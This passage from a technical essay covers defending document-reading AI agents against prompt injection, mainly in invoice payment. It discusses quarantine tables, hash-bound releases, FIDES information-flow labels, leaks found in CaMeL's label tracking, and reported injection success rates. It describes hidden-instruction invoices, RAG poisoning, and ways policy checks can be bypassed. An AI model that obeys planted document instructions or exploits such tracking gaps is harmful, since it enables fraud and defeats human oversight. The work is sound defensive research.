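Premise 4 is hardest to satisfy for material the agent fetches as it works, such as web pages and bank records. A person cannot review each item in time. In the Bunq test, the planted line was in a record that came from the bank itself. The company can either do without such material or let a model read it under restrictions.

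### From received to released

A document can be in one of six states.

| State | What the agent can do with it | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Nothing, while the checks run | Held, released |
| Held | Nothing | Restricted use, released, rejected |
| Restricted use | Read it under limits that stop it triggering actions | Held, released, rejected |
| Released | Use it for the purposes named in the release | Recalled |
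| Rejected | Nothing, though the company keeps a copy as evidence | Held, if someone reopens the case |
| Recalled | Nothing, while staff undo its effects | Held, rejected |

The first three states all count as quarantine. Even a correctly signed invoice starts there, and software releases it moments later if it passes the checks. If the agent could instead read each document until a check failed, an attacker could have the few seconds needed to trigger a payment.

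The next table shows one way to decide what happens to an invoice. Software checks the rows from the top and applies the first one that fits. "Registered" means that the supplier is in the company's records, with a bank account and telephone number that someone has confirmed.

| Signature | Path | Supplier | Contents | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | Any | Hidden text, or page and extracted text differ | Hold for security staff |
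| Any | Any | Not registered | No such problem | Hold until purchasing registers the supplier |
| Any | Any | Registered | Account or amount differs from the company's records | Hold and call the supplier |
| Broken | Any | Registered | Match the records | Hold and ask for the original file |
| Missing, though this supplier normally signs | Any | Registered | Match | Hold and ask for a signed copy |
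| Missing, and this supplier never signs | Gap or unknown forwarder | Registered | Match | Hold and call the supplier |
| Valid | Gap or unknown forwarder | Registered | Match | Release if the signed text names this buyer, otherwise hold |
| Valid, or missing from a supplier that never signs | Expected | Registered | Match | Release |
| Anything else | | | | Hold |

The fake invoice of October 2026 would stop at the first row because of its invisible text. Without that text, it would stop at the second row unless the company already bought from the cybersecurity firm that the attackers named. If the company did, the invoice would probably stop at the third row because of its bank account. The third row would also stop the genuine, validly signed Harrow invoice into which a clerk had pasted a thief's account number. An inflated bill that stays within the agreed order would pass every row,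 because nothing in it conflicts with the company's records.

The agent should have no part in applying the table, because it could be persuaded to choose the last "Release" row. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators, not the AI system, should decide when human approval is required.

### Checking before indexing

With RAG, documents have to be checked before they are indexed, because any later question may bring an indexed passage into the model's context. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called PoisonedRAG, in which just five planted passages per question produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time on one standard set of questions. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the questions in advance and could write to the document store, but anyone whose email is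 indexed without a check can also write to the store.

Deleting the file an hour later doesn't undo the exposure, because the agent may already have used it to answer a question or saved a note about it in memory.

Some companies might prefer to index everything on arrival, mark held passages, and filter them out of the search results. Release is then instant because the software only has to change a mark. But one query written without the filter exposes the whole quarantine. Held files can also affect the results when the filter is applied. Keyword search engines commonly give rare words more weight, and they count rarity across the entire index. Many held files containing the word "indemnity" would lower that word's weight and could change which released contract ranks first, so the equation above would not hold even though no held passage appeared. A separate index for held files avoids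 both problems.

The company also has to keep automatic indexers out of the quarantine folder. An ordinary file-search program will index whatever it can open.

### When a check cannot finish

A checker may crash on a strange file, run out of time, or fail to reach the server that lists revoked certificates. The system then needs a default. If the default is to release the document, an attacker can send a file that crashes the checker instead of having to make a forgery that passes the checks.

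Official rules mostly favour holding unverified documents. An information-flow control from the American standards institute NIST, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Security And Privacy Policy Filters*, lets an organisation choose whether to block, strip, modify or quarantine data after a filter fails, but not to pass it on unchanged. GCSB advises blocking files that a filter cannot inspect and raising an alert. For archives built to exhaust a filter's memory or disk space, it suggests setting a limit at which inspection stops and the content stays blocked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents in general stop and escalate to a person when uncertain.

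If documents are held by default and the revocation server is down for a morning, every signed invoice waits, and a manager with suppliers on the phone may order the check switched off. Distinguishing checks that failed from checks that could not run relieves most of that pressure. When a check could not run, software can retry it every few minutes, and a person needs to see the file only if the retries keep failing.

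### Releasing one exact file

Suppose a reviewer approves "invoice-4471.pdf" in the supplier portal, and a thief with Harrow's portal password replaces the file ten minutes later. If the release applies to the name, the agent pays the thief. The release therefore has to name the file's hash. Building on the signed extraction record described earlier, the company can write

ρ = (H(f), H(t), permitted uses, who released it, why, date)

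for the file f and its extracted text t, and sign the result. When the agent asks for the invoice, the reading tool hashes what is there now and looks for a matching ρ. The replacement has a different hash, so no release covers it and it goes back to the start as a received document.

The reading tool must repeat this lookup every time it reads a document. Similarly, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that if a system checks access permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

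In *Policy-Governed RAG*, Le Ray (2025) proposes something similar for whole document collections. When a company puts a new version of its collection into use, the system issues a signed "promotion receipt" with the SHA-256 hashes of the snapshots, the policy versions in force and the results of the checks. The design shows what a release record could contain, but Le Ray, an independent researcher, presents it as a specification that nobody has yet deployed or validated.

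Exact hashes cause some extra work. A web page that shows the date may have a different hash on every visit, so the company has to release a saved copy rather than the address. A contract that someone re-saves goes back into quarantine even if its wording is unchanged. A rule to approve everything from Harrow would avoid this work, but it would approve a source rather than specific documents, so anything a thief sent from Harrow's mailbox would also be released.

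The payment system must also check for duplicates, because a matching hash does not make an invoice payable twice. If Harrow's released invoice, number 4471, arrives again after the company has paid it, the bytes are identical and ρ still covers them.

The list of permitted uses limits the damage from a hasty approval. A reviewer might release a supplier's brochure only for answering questions about pumps. If the brochure also mentions new bank details, the agent should not be able to use them for payments, because nobody released the brochure for that purpose.

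### 317 documents a day

To estimate how much work quarantine creates, suppose a company receives 10,000 documents a day, of which 20 are bad. Its checks hold 90% of the bad documents and 3% of the good ones.

held bad documents = 0.90 × 20 = 18
held good documents = 0.03 × 9,980 ≈ 299
total held ≈ 317

Two bad documents get through immediately. Reviewing the 317 documents held each day takes about 26 hours at five minutes each, which is more than three people can do in a working day. If a smaller team can review only 250 a day, more than 1,300 documents will be waiting after 20 working days.

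A 3% false-alarm rate already assumes fairly good evidence about senders and routes. If the company instead held every document without a valid signature, and a fifth of its genuine documents but none of the bad ones had one, it would hold about 8,000 documents a day.

The usual objection to quarantine is that reviewers get tired and approve everything. The numbers make this quite likely. Only about one held document in 18 is bad, so someone who clicks "release" without looking is right 94% of the time, and hears complaints only about the documents that they keep back. If reviewers recognise a share r of the bad documents they see, the number that reach the agent each day is

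2 + 18(1 − r)

This is 3.8 when r is 90%, and 11 when r is 50%. When r is zero, it is 20, the same as with no quarantine, so the quarantine only adds delay.

A stricter check can therefore let more bad documents reach the agent. A check that holds 95% of bad documents but also 6% of good ones would send reviewers about 618 documents, 19 of them bad. If reviewers catch a share r of those 19, then 1 + 19(1 − r) bad documents reach the agent. Reviewers who caught 90% under the old check would have to catch at least 85% of the bad documents in a queue almost twice as long, or more would get through than before.

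#### Tiers, call-backs and second reviewers

The best reply to the objection is to sort the queue by what each document could do. Many held documents are newsletters and sales brochures that can stay in quarantine until somebody asks for them. Suppose that 60 of the 317 could cause a payment or change a supplier's details, and that 15 of the 18 bad documents are among them. A reviewer of those 60 would find something wrong with one in four, compared with about one in 18 across the whole queue, and so would have much more reason to stay alert. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also grade approval by risk, suggesting that several agents agree before an action with moderate stakes and that a person also approve when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents adds little assurance if they all read the same forged invoice.

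For that top tier, the reviewer should call Harrow on the number in the company's own records to confirm whether it changed its bank account, which is more reliable than inspecting the page. The reviewer shouldn't use the number on the invoice, since a forger would print their own, or reply to the email, since a thief may control the mailbox. GCSB's rule for government agencies fits this case, because it keeps suspicious data blocked until a trusted source "other than the originator" has reviewed and approved it.

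When reviewers confirm new bank details by calling the telephone number on file, a thief has a reason to change that number first. The thief could send notice of a new number in March and new bank details in May. Changes to contact details therefore belong in the same tier as changes of account, and the reviewer should confirm them by calling the old number.

Requiring two people to release a document helps if they work independently. If the first reviewer misses a share m of the day's 18 bad documents, and the second misses a share c of those, 18 × m × c are released. If m and c are both 20%, that is about 0.7 a day, compared with 3.6 for one reviewer. But if the second reviewer signs whatever the first has signed, c is 100%, and the company doubles its review costs without catching any more bad documents. Giving the reviewers different jobs makes this less likely. One could call the supplier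 while the other compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, much as Clark and Wilson wanted.

The company can also measure r instead of guessing it. Airports test luggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray screens. A finance department could similarly add a few fake invoices to the queue each week, set up so that nothing gets paid if a reviewer releases one.

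Reviewer fatigue is a strong objection to one long queue in which every document gets the same glance. It is a much weaker objection to reviewing 60 documents a day and making a telephone call for each change of account, though a small company may not have enough staff even for that.

### Recalling a document after a mistaken release

Some bad documents will get through quarantine, so the company needs a way to revoke a release. Withdrawing ρ stops the agent from reading the file again. Staff then have to remove its passages from the index and find everything the agent did with the file, including answers, saved notes and payments.

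This is possible only if the system kept a record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and preventing the agent from writing to its own logs. If each log entry includes the document's hash, searching for that hash lists every task in which the agent read the document. The partners also recommend being able to roll an agent back to an earlier known-good state. A payment that has left the bank may be impossible to reverse, which is a reason to delay the first payment to any new account by a day or two.

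Often the company knows that an answer was wrong but not which document caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing a malicious answer to the passages responsible. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) gives each passage a responsibility score, based on how the system retrieved it and how it relates to the response.

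Suppose an agent gives a wrong account number in an answer based on passages p₁ to p₁₀. An investigator can ask the question again ten times, leaving out a different passage each time. If the wrong number disappears only when p₄ is missing, p₄ is the likely source, and the investigator can use its hash to trace the file and the sender.

Removing one passage at a time would fail against PoisonedRAG, because the attacker plants five passages that support the same answer, and four would remain. The investigator would have to remove passages in groups, such as all those from one sender at a time. Good provenance records make these groups easy to form.

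A passage can lead to a wrong answer without being malicious, because it may contain a typing error or the model may have misread it. Traceback identifies suspect passages for a person to examine, and it can't begin until someone notices the error. In accounts payable, that may not happen until Harrow asks weeks later why it hasn't been paid, so the logs must be kept at least that long.

### Official guidance

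Government advice supports most of these steps but seldom describes quarantine specifically for an agent's documents. *AI Data Security*, which the NSA published in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain, comes close. It recommends checking data before taking it in, signing it on entry, and recording later changes in a signed, append-only ledger.

NSA and its partners lean toward rejecting data that fails checks. They write that "suspicious data should not be stored" and that whoever downloads a file should discard it if its hash is wrong. They mention flagging altered data for review only for the curators of a collection. Their advice mainly concerns the huge datasets used to train models, where losing one picture and its caption hardly matters. A company that discards an invoice may lose the record of a real debt or evidence of a forgery, so it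 does better to adopt the checks but keep the files that fail them.

The six-agency guidance on agents is more recent. CISA (2026), the American cyber-security agency, announced it on 1 May. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring human approval before any high-impact action. By that standard, an agent could prepare a large payment but should not send it without a person's approval, even when the invoice has passed every check. The guidance uses the word "quarantine" for an agent's requests to delete logs, which should wait until a person has reviewed them. It also warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, but does not estimate how many approvals a person can handle properly.

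In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advised individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks and have a person review and approve what the agents do.

### Research on the point of entry

Researchers have studied how to poison a document store far more than how to control what enters it. Xu and colleagues collected 135 works on the security of RAG, published up to 30 April 2026, and sorted each attack and defence by the stage at which it first acts. Of the 64 papers on attacks, 42 describe attacks that begin before retrieval, by planting material in the store, while four of the 56 papers on defences describe defences that work mainly at that stage.

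Two of those four are the traceback methods, which help after an attack has done damage. The others are D-RAG, which decentralises provenance and access control, and *Proof-Carrying Answers*, which uses cryptography to tie an answer to its evidence. Most of the remaining defences either filter passages at retrieval or limit what the model does with them. Many of these look for text that seems abnormal, but Xu and colleagues point out that recent attacks use fluent passages that fit in with the rest of the store, and recommend that defences rely more on provenance.

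The count is a rough guide. A language model did the first rounds of screening, and experts then chose 132 of 552 eligible works, so a different panel might have reached different totals. The survey also covers only work on RAG, so it leaves out mail filters, supplier registration and other ordinary controls that many companies already apply before a document reaches an index.

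## Reading an unverified document without obeying it

Some work requires a company's agent to read unverified documents. A help desk has to answer strangers, and a purchasing department has to read a stranger's offer before deciding whether to register the sender as a supplier. The restricted-use state covers these cases, and the company's fifth premise is that a document read in this state cannot trigger actions.

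The designs that come closest to satisfying the premise let a document supply data but not decide what the agent does. Let e(d) stand for the few values that the agent takes from an unverified document d, such as an amount and an invoice number. For a request u and released documents R, the agent's actions A should satisfy

A(u, R, d) = A(u, R, d′) whenever e(d) = e(d′)

Two invoices with the same amount and number then lead to the same payment, whatever else their senders wrote in them. This condition is weaker than the one for full quarantine, because a sender can still change the payment by changing the amount. It also doesn't specify how the agent obtains e(d). If a model reads the invoice to find the amount, an injection in the invoice can manipulate the model's output.

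### Two models, and tools for only one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A planning model takes the user's requests and can use tools. A reading model handles untrusted text and has no tools, on the assumption that an attacker may take it over at any moment. Ordinary software passes material between them and stores it in named variables.

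1. The planning model asks for the email. The software fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the planning model only that name.
2. The planning model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The software sends the text to the reading model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The planning model asks the software to show $VAR2 to the user.

The planning model never receives the email. It doesn't receive the summary either, because a manipulated reading model could copy the attacker's instruction into it. Willison allows one exception, when the reading model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The software can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the planning model.

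Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model undoes the protection. The user can still be tricked, since $VAR2 could contain a request to paste confidential text into a website.

Another weakness is that the planning model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. If $VAR2 holds the account number from a forged invoice, the thief's number reaches the payment system unchecked. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by turning the user's request into a short program. It checks the inputs and outputs of each step to control where data goes, as Willison explains. FIDES, a Microsoft design from the same year, uses labels for the same purpose.

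### Labels, variables and policy checks in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach an integrity label to every piece of data that the agent handles. The label is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and it starts with the tool that fetches the data. Writing ⊔ for "combined with", the rule for combining data is

T ⊔ T = T
T ⊔ U = U
U ⊔ U = U

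A model's answer gets the combined label of everything in its context, because no one can reliably tell which words influenced it. A single email from a stranger therefore makes every later answer in the conversation untrusted. Biba's looser policy similarly lowered the integrity level of a program that read a low-integrity file.

FIDES avoids much of this loss by hiding data from the planning model. Software checks each field a tool returns. If a field's label would lower the conversation's label, the software moves the field into a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Trusted fields stay visible, so in a bank record the planning model might see the date and amount but not the description, which the sender wrote. Labelling by field could have kept the planted line in the Bunq test away from the planning model, even though the rest of the record was genuine.

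The planning model can find out what a variable contains by querying a separate reading model that has no tools. It specifies the type of answer, such as a number or a choice from a list. The software then uses constrained decoding to restrict the reading model's output to text that fits this type. The answer goes into a new variable, which is still untrusted. The planning model can also open a variable directly, but the contents then enter the conversation and lower its label.

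FIDES records the type of an answer alongside its label, because some types carry less information than others. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, while free text can carry any amount. A company may let the planning model read an untrusted yes-or-no answer and still make payments, because nobody can fit an instruction into one bit.

Before each tool call that could do harm, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. The basic policy requires

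ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argument n) = T

where ℓ(call) is the label of the conversation in which the model chose the call. A finer policy can set a separate rule for each argument. Costa and colleagues give the example of a message whose recipient must be trusted while its text may come from a web search. No language model takes part in the check, so persuasive wording in a document has no effect on it.

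FIDES also labels data with the people who may read it. If Alice and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a text based on both. A policy can then block an email that sends the text to anyone else, which limits leaks of the kind that Superhuman AI suffered.

### Paying Harrow's invoice under these rules

Suppose an accountant types, "Prepare a payment for the invoice that Harrow Pumps sent today." The request is trusted but the invoice is not, so the agent handles the invoice as follows.

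1. The planning model calls the mail tool. The software puts the invoice's text into a variable, #invoice, because the text is untrusted.
2. The planning model asks the reading model for the total as a number, and for the invoice number as a string of at most 20 letters and digits. The answers go into #total and #number.
3. The planning model looks up Harrow Pumps in the company's supplier register, which returns Harrow's bank account with the label T.
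4. The planning model calls the payment tool with the account from the register, #total and #number.
5. The software checks the call against the policy. If the call passes, the software fills in the values and prepares the payment.

A suitable policy for the payment tool would look like this.

| Part of the call | Where it comes from | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to pay | The accountant's request | T | Must be T |
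| Bank account | The supplier register | T | Must be T |
| Amount | The PDF | U, number | May be U, up to the sum still open on the purchase order |
| Invoice number | The PDF | U, short string | May be U, if the company has not already paid it |

The payment doesn't use the account number printed on the invoice, so a thief gains nothing by changing it or by hiding an instruction to change it. The hidden instruction of October 2026 would also fail, because the reading model has no tool for forwarding email. A forged invoice in Harrow's name might still cause a payment, but the money would go to the real Harrow. If Harrow changes banks, someone has to confirm the change and update the register before payments go to the new account.

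This example is fairly easy because the accountant named the supplier. If the request were to pay everything that arrived today, the supplier's name would have to come from each invoice. The reading model could pick it from a list of registered suppliers. With 500 names on the list, the sender of an invoice controls about 9 bits (log₂ 500), which is enough to choose which supplier gets paid but not to add a new one.

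### A false value of the right type

These rules don't guarantee that the amount is correct. If the reading model returns 9,800 instead of 980, the answer is still a number, and it passes if the purchase order covers it. The amount could be wrong because Harrow made a mistake, someone altered the bill, or an instruction in the text manipulated the reading model.

Limiting the type of an answer limits how much text an attacker can pass on, but not how much damage the answer can do. An amount below 100,000.00 is one of ten million possible values, or about 23 bits, which is too little for a useful instruction but enough for an inflated bill. If the agent asks only whether the goods match the order, a single bit may decide whether the company pays $88,000. Before making an exception for short answers, a company should therefore consider what depends on the answer as well as its length.

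The rule for the bank account is essential, but the published tests of FIDES omitted it. Their policy for sending money checked the label of the call but not the labels of its arguments. An agent could therefore take the payee's account from a bill, keep it in a variable and pay it without breaking any rule. An attacker could exploit this with a document like *AutoDojo*'s fraudulent bill.

False text can also reach people. In one attack that Costa and colleagues tested, planted text makes the assistant recommend a place to visit. They do not try to prevent such attacks, because the attacks change only the wording of the answer. The answer keeps its untrusted label, which the screen can display. But an accountant who reads in a summary that Harrow has confirmed a new account may ignore the label and update the register by hand.

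### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and messaging on Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. In their attack, the attacker knows which tools the agent has. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both long out of date.

The table compares FIDES with a basic agent that has no variables. The completion rates are for runs without an attack, and the averages weight the four settings equally.

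| Agent | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 | Banking tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 84.3% | 84.0% | 96.2% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 41.9% | 44.4% | 37.5% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 60.6% | 77.6% | 78.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 50.0% | 60.8% | 56.2% |

The policy checks stop the attacks, while the variables help the agent complete more tasks. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the planning model could open a variable, read the attacker's text and continue working. With the checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than the basic agent's when both used o1.

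Costa and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest. It is 23 points on average with o1, and 40 points in banking, the setting closest to accounts payable.

The zeros also need some qualification. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on. Costa and colleagues excluded them after reviewing each by hand, for example because the benchmark had counted a tool call that the policy blocked. They had also labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to label its fields without a list of future attacks, and any attacker who finds a field wrongly labelled T can exploit it.

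### Label creep

Policy checks halved the number of tasks the basic agent completed, even when nobody attacked it. With GPT-4o, its completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. The cause is label creep, in which one untrusted item restricts everything after it. For example, an agent that reads a stranger's newsletter cannot later pay an invoice in the same conversation, even if the invoice is fully verified.

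Long conversations make this worse. If each item the agent reads has a 10% chance of being untrusted, the chance that the conversation is still trusted after 20 items is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Variables prevent label creep as long as the planning model doesn't read their contents. Avoiding unnecessary reading also helps. In one Slack task, GPT-4o requested a list of channels even though the user had already named the channel, and reading the list lowered the label for no benefit. A company can also start a new conversation for each invoice, provided that nothing from the old one carries over without its label.

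Label creep gives developers a reason to relabel data as trusted, which can be dangerous. Costa and colleagues mention upgrading a document from U to T after an injection detector has passed it, but warn against relying too much on such detectors. The *AutoDojo* bill would have become trusted this way because it got past PIGuard.

A label can also assign too much trust from the start. One banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see dates and amounts, which counted as trusted, but not descriptions. It judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed. But the sender chooses the amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger the same change with an odd payment. The bank's record of the amount is accurate, but the label should reflect who could have chosen it. FIDES can express this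 with a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written a value. Combining two values then combines their lists.

### When the next step depends on the document

Variables are enough when the agent can plan every step in advance. "Send my three latest emails to a colleague" needs the same two tool calls whatever the emails contain. Variables aren't enough for "If one of them asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar", because the agent needs information from the emails to choose its next step.

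FIDES can handle the meeting with a yes-or-no question. The reading model outputs whether an email contains a request, and the planning model reads the answer. If the answer is yes, the planning model has the details extracted into a variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. Untrusted text therefore determines whether an event appears in the calendar. A stranger can use this to create a false appointment, but not to make the agent choose a different tool.

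An accounts-payable agent could sort its mail the same way, into invoices, reminders, changes of bank details and everything else. The company would write a procedure for each category in advance. Willison describes a related pattern for searching files, in which a separate agent reads each file and may report only whether it is relevant.

Fixed choices don't help when the document contains the instructions for the task. An employee may ask the agent to open a file and do what it says, as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks do. About 44% of the banking tasks depend on what the agent reads, and it can plan the other 56% in advance. FIDES with o1 and policy checks completed 56.2%, so a better model would probably not complete many more under the same policies. Allowing yes-or-no answers and fixed choices, which these tests did not use, might let the agent complete some of the rest.

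For the rest, a person has to release the file first or confirm the action, and frequent confirmations bring back reviewer fatigue.

### Guarantees end where the tracking ends

A policy check can't be more reliable than the labels it receives. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, point out that the guarantees of label tracking hold only where labels are tracked, and that tracking is rarely complete. They found two leaks in CaMeL.

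One arises when a program skips a step. Garby and colleagues' example concerns a secret bank balance, but the same pattern can defeat an integrity label. Suppose an agent runs this program and the "urgent" mark comes from an untrusted invoice.

pay = yes
wait = yes
if the invoice is marked urgent: wait = no
if wait = yes: pay = no
if pay = yes: prepare the payment

For an urgent invoice, *wait* becomes "no" and gets the label U. The program then skips the fourth line, so *pay* is still "yes" and still trusted, and the payment passes the check. For an ordinary invoice, *pay* becomes "no". The untrusted mark has determined whether to pay, but no label shows this, because the tracking raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes.

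CaMeL's other leak is outside the tracked program. Ordinary software runs the program and retries it when it fails, and the tracking does not cover these retries. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, so an attacker can learn the whole secret by repeating the attempt with different questions.

Garby and colleagues criticize FIDES more mildly. By design, FIDES does not track what an agent's choice of tools reveals about secret data, and it offers an exception for short answers. They accept that both design decisions are defensible, but object that an auditor looking at a single run cannot tell an intended exception from a real leak.

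Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and every operation passes the labels on. To treat an untrusted value as trusted, a programmer must write an explicit *endorse* command, which an auditor can search for. Other commands copy or clear a conversation, so a program can isolate untrusted text where it needs to, without a fixed division into two models.

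Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that inputs with a restrictive label cannot change the probabilities of results without that label, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof also covers agents that write and run their own code. If a program uses *endorse* on an untrusted value, the integrity guarantee weakens, but the secrecy guarantee still holds.

They also tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate. This suggests that strict tracking need not reduce task completion as much as it did in the FIDES tests, although the agents and models differ. The proof covers only how the language handles labels, so an attack can still succeed through something the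 policy allows.

Tracking begins when software first attaches a label. If an accountant copies new bank details from an email into a request to the agent, FIDES treats them as trusted because it assumes everything the user types is trustworthy. A thief's account already in the supplier register is also labeled T (trusted) when the agent looks it up.

### Source labels inside the model

FIDES and LLMbda control what surrounds the model without changing the model. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) builds the distinction into the model. The application assigns each token (a word or part of a word) to one of four rings.

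| Ring | Source of the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator's standing instructions |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output |
| 2 | The user, and other content that the company trusts |
| 3 | Untrusted external content |

A language model processes each token by drawing on earlier ones. A score, called attention, determines how much it draws on each. Normally the score depends on what the tokens contain and gives no separate weight to their source. Zhang and colleagues add a term for the source. For a token i and an earlier token j, in rings rᵢ and rⱼ, the score is

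aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The first part measures how well the contents of the two tokens match. B is a table of 16 numbers, one for each pair of rings. Its entries start at −δ, a large negative number, where a token in ring 1 or 2 draws on one in ring 3, and at zero everywhere else, and the final stage of training then adjusts them. The influence of token j is proportional to the exponential of the score, so a δ of 10 would divide that influence by about 22,000. The penalty has to apply to ring 2 as well, because a user's words that come after a document could otherwise absorb its content and pass it on.

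The design also adds a learned marker to each token to show its ring. Zhang and colleagues trained the altered models on about 105,000 ordinary examples and then on another 60,200 examples, 24,079 of which contained an injection. They used four small open models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters.

Three sets of attacks that differed from the training data succeeded at most 0.05% of the time, compared with 3% to 84% against the original models. Models given the same injection training without the rings still had rates of up to 18%, so the rings add some protection. When Zhang and colleagues set B to zero in the finished models, these attacks succeeded between 12% and 98% of the time, which shows that most of the protection comes from B. Two kinds of attack that used full knowledge of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded less than 2% of the time.

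These rates are impressive, but they may not carry over to invoices. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design suppresses everything in ring 3, including legitimate content. If the company puts Harrow's invoice in ring 3, the model may be unable to read the amount, but in ring 2 nothing suppresses an instruction hidden inside the invoice.

The training data avoided this dilemma. Only the planted instruction was in ring 3, while the document around it was in ring 2, so the labels marked exactly where the attack was. A company would have to find the planted line before it could label an invoice that way. The tests of general usefulness do not cover this case either, because they used ordinary requests without untrusted documents. Zhang and colleagues suggest using more rings, or combining milder suppression with a detector. The current design suits text that the model should ignore better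 than text that it has to read.

### Training against injection, and current success rates

Most companies use a commercial model and depend on the developer's ordinary training against injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from OpenAI's tests of August 2026. Malicious instructions inside emails, web pages, files and similar material succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against two related models, Terra and Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a company worried about documents, but they describe OpenAI's test environments and do not give the chance of a breach in practice.

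Newer models seem to resist injection better. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a September commentary, describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as more robust against injection than Sol. The same month, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

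An attack that rarely succeeds on one attempt can succeed often when the attacker keeps trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in tests by the security company Gray Swan, a single very strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance that at least one attempt succeeded rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been about 38% and 99%. The lower measured rates suggest that repeated attacks succeed quickly in some situations and keep failing in others.

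An attack's success also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. Both models are now several releases old, but anyone who can email a company every day can still make many attempts.

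Trained resistance is still useful in a system like FIDES, particularly in the reading model, because no label prevents that model from returning a false amount. A successful attack on the reading model produces one wrong amount, which the payment policy can cap, whereas a successful attack on an agent with tools and no labels could let the attacker use the mailbox and the payment system.

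## Keeping provenance through summaries, indexes and memory

A company may correctly label an invoice as unverified when it arrives but lose the label before its agent makes a payment. Software usually splits a document into passages and computes an embedding of each, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning and makes it searchable. It may also produce a summary, a graph of facts or a note in the agent's memory. Each of these is a new piece of data with its own hash. It carries the invoice's label only if the software that made it copied the label, and the company's sixth premise is that this always happens.

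Provenance laundering occurs when content loses its "untrusted" label as it is summarised, indexed, stored in memory or passed on. The content then appears to come from a trusted source.

### From forged invoice to remembered fact

Suppose a forged invoice in Harrow's name arrives on 2 March and lists a new bank account ending in 902. The company cannot verify it, but lets a model without tools summarise it for the purchasing team.

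| Date | What the system stores | Source on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The forged invoice | Unknown sender, unverified |
| 2 March | A summary: "Harrow bills $9,800, payable to the account ending in 902" | The summarising model |
| 5 March | A memory note: "Harrow's account ends in 902" | The accounts-payable agent |
| 14 April | A payment request that uses this account | The company's own memory |

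By April the company may have rejected the invoice, but the note is still there. A signature on the note would verify, because the agent wrote it. Searching the logs for the invoice's hash would find the model that read the invoice in March, but not the payment in April.

To prevent this, software has to store a list of sources with everything it derives. If a new item y is made from inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

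sources(y) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)

FIDES already combines labels this way within one session, but here the list has to be saved with the note and loaded again in April. The agent may use the note for a payment only if the company has released every document on the list for payments. When staff recall a document, they can also find every summary and note derived from it.

The drawback is label creep that lasts for months. If a model has twenty documents in its context when it writes a note, the note inherits all twenty as sources. A monthly summary of supplier mail would almost always contain something unverified. Writing one note per document keeps the source lists short. If a fact matters, someone can call Harrow to check it, and the company can store a new entry with the call as its source.

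### Poisoned memories

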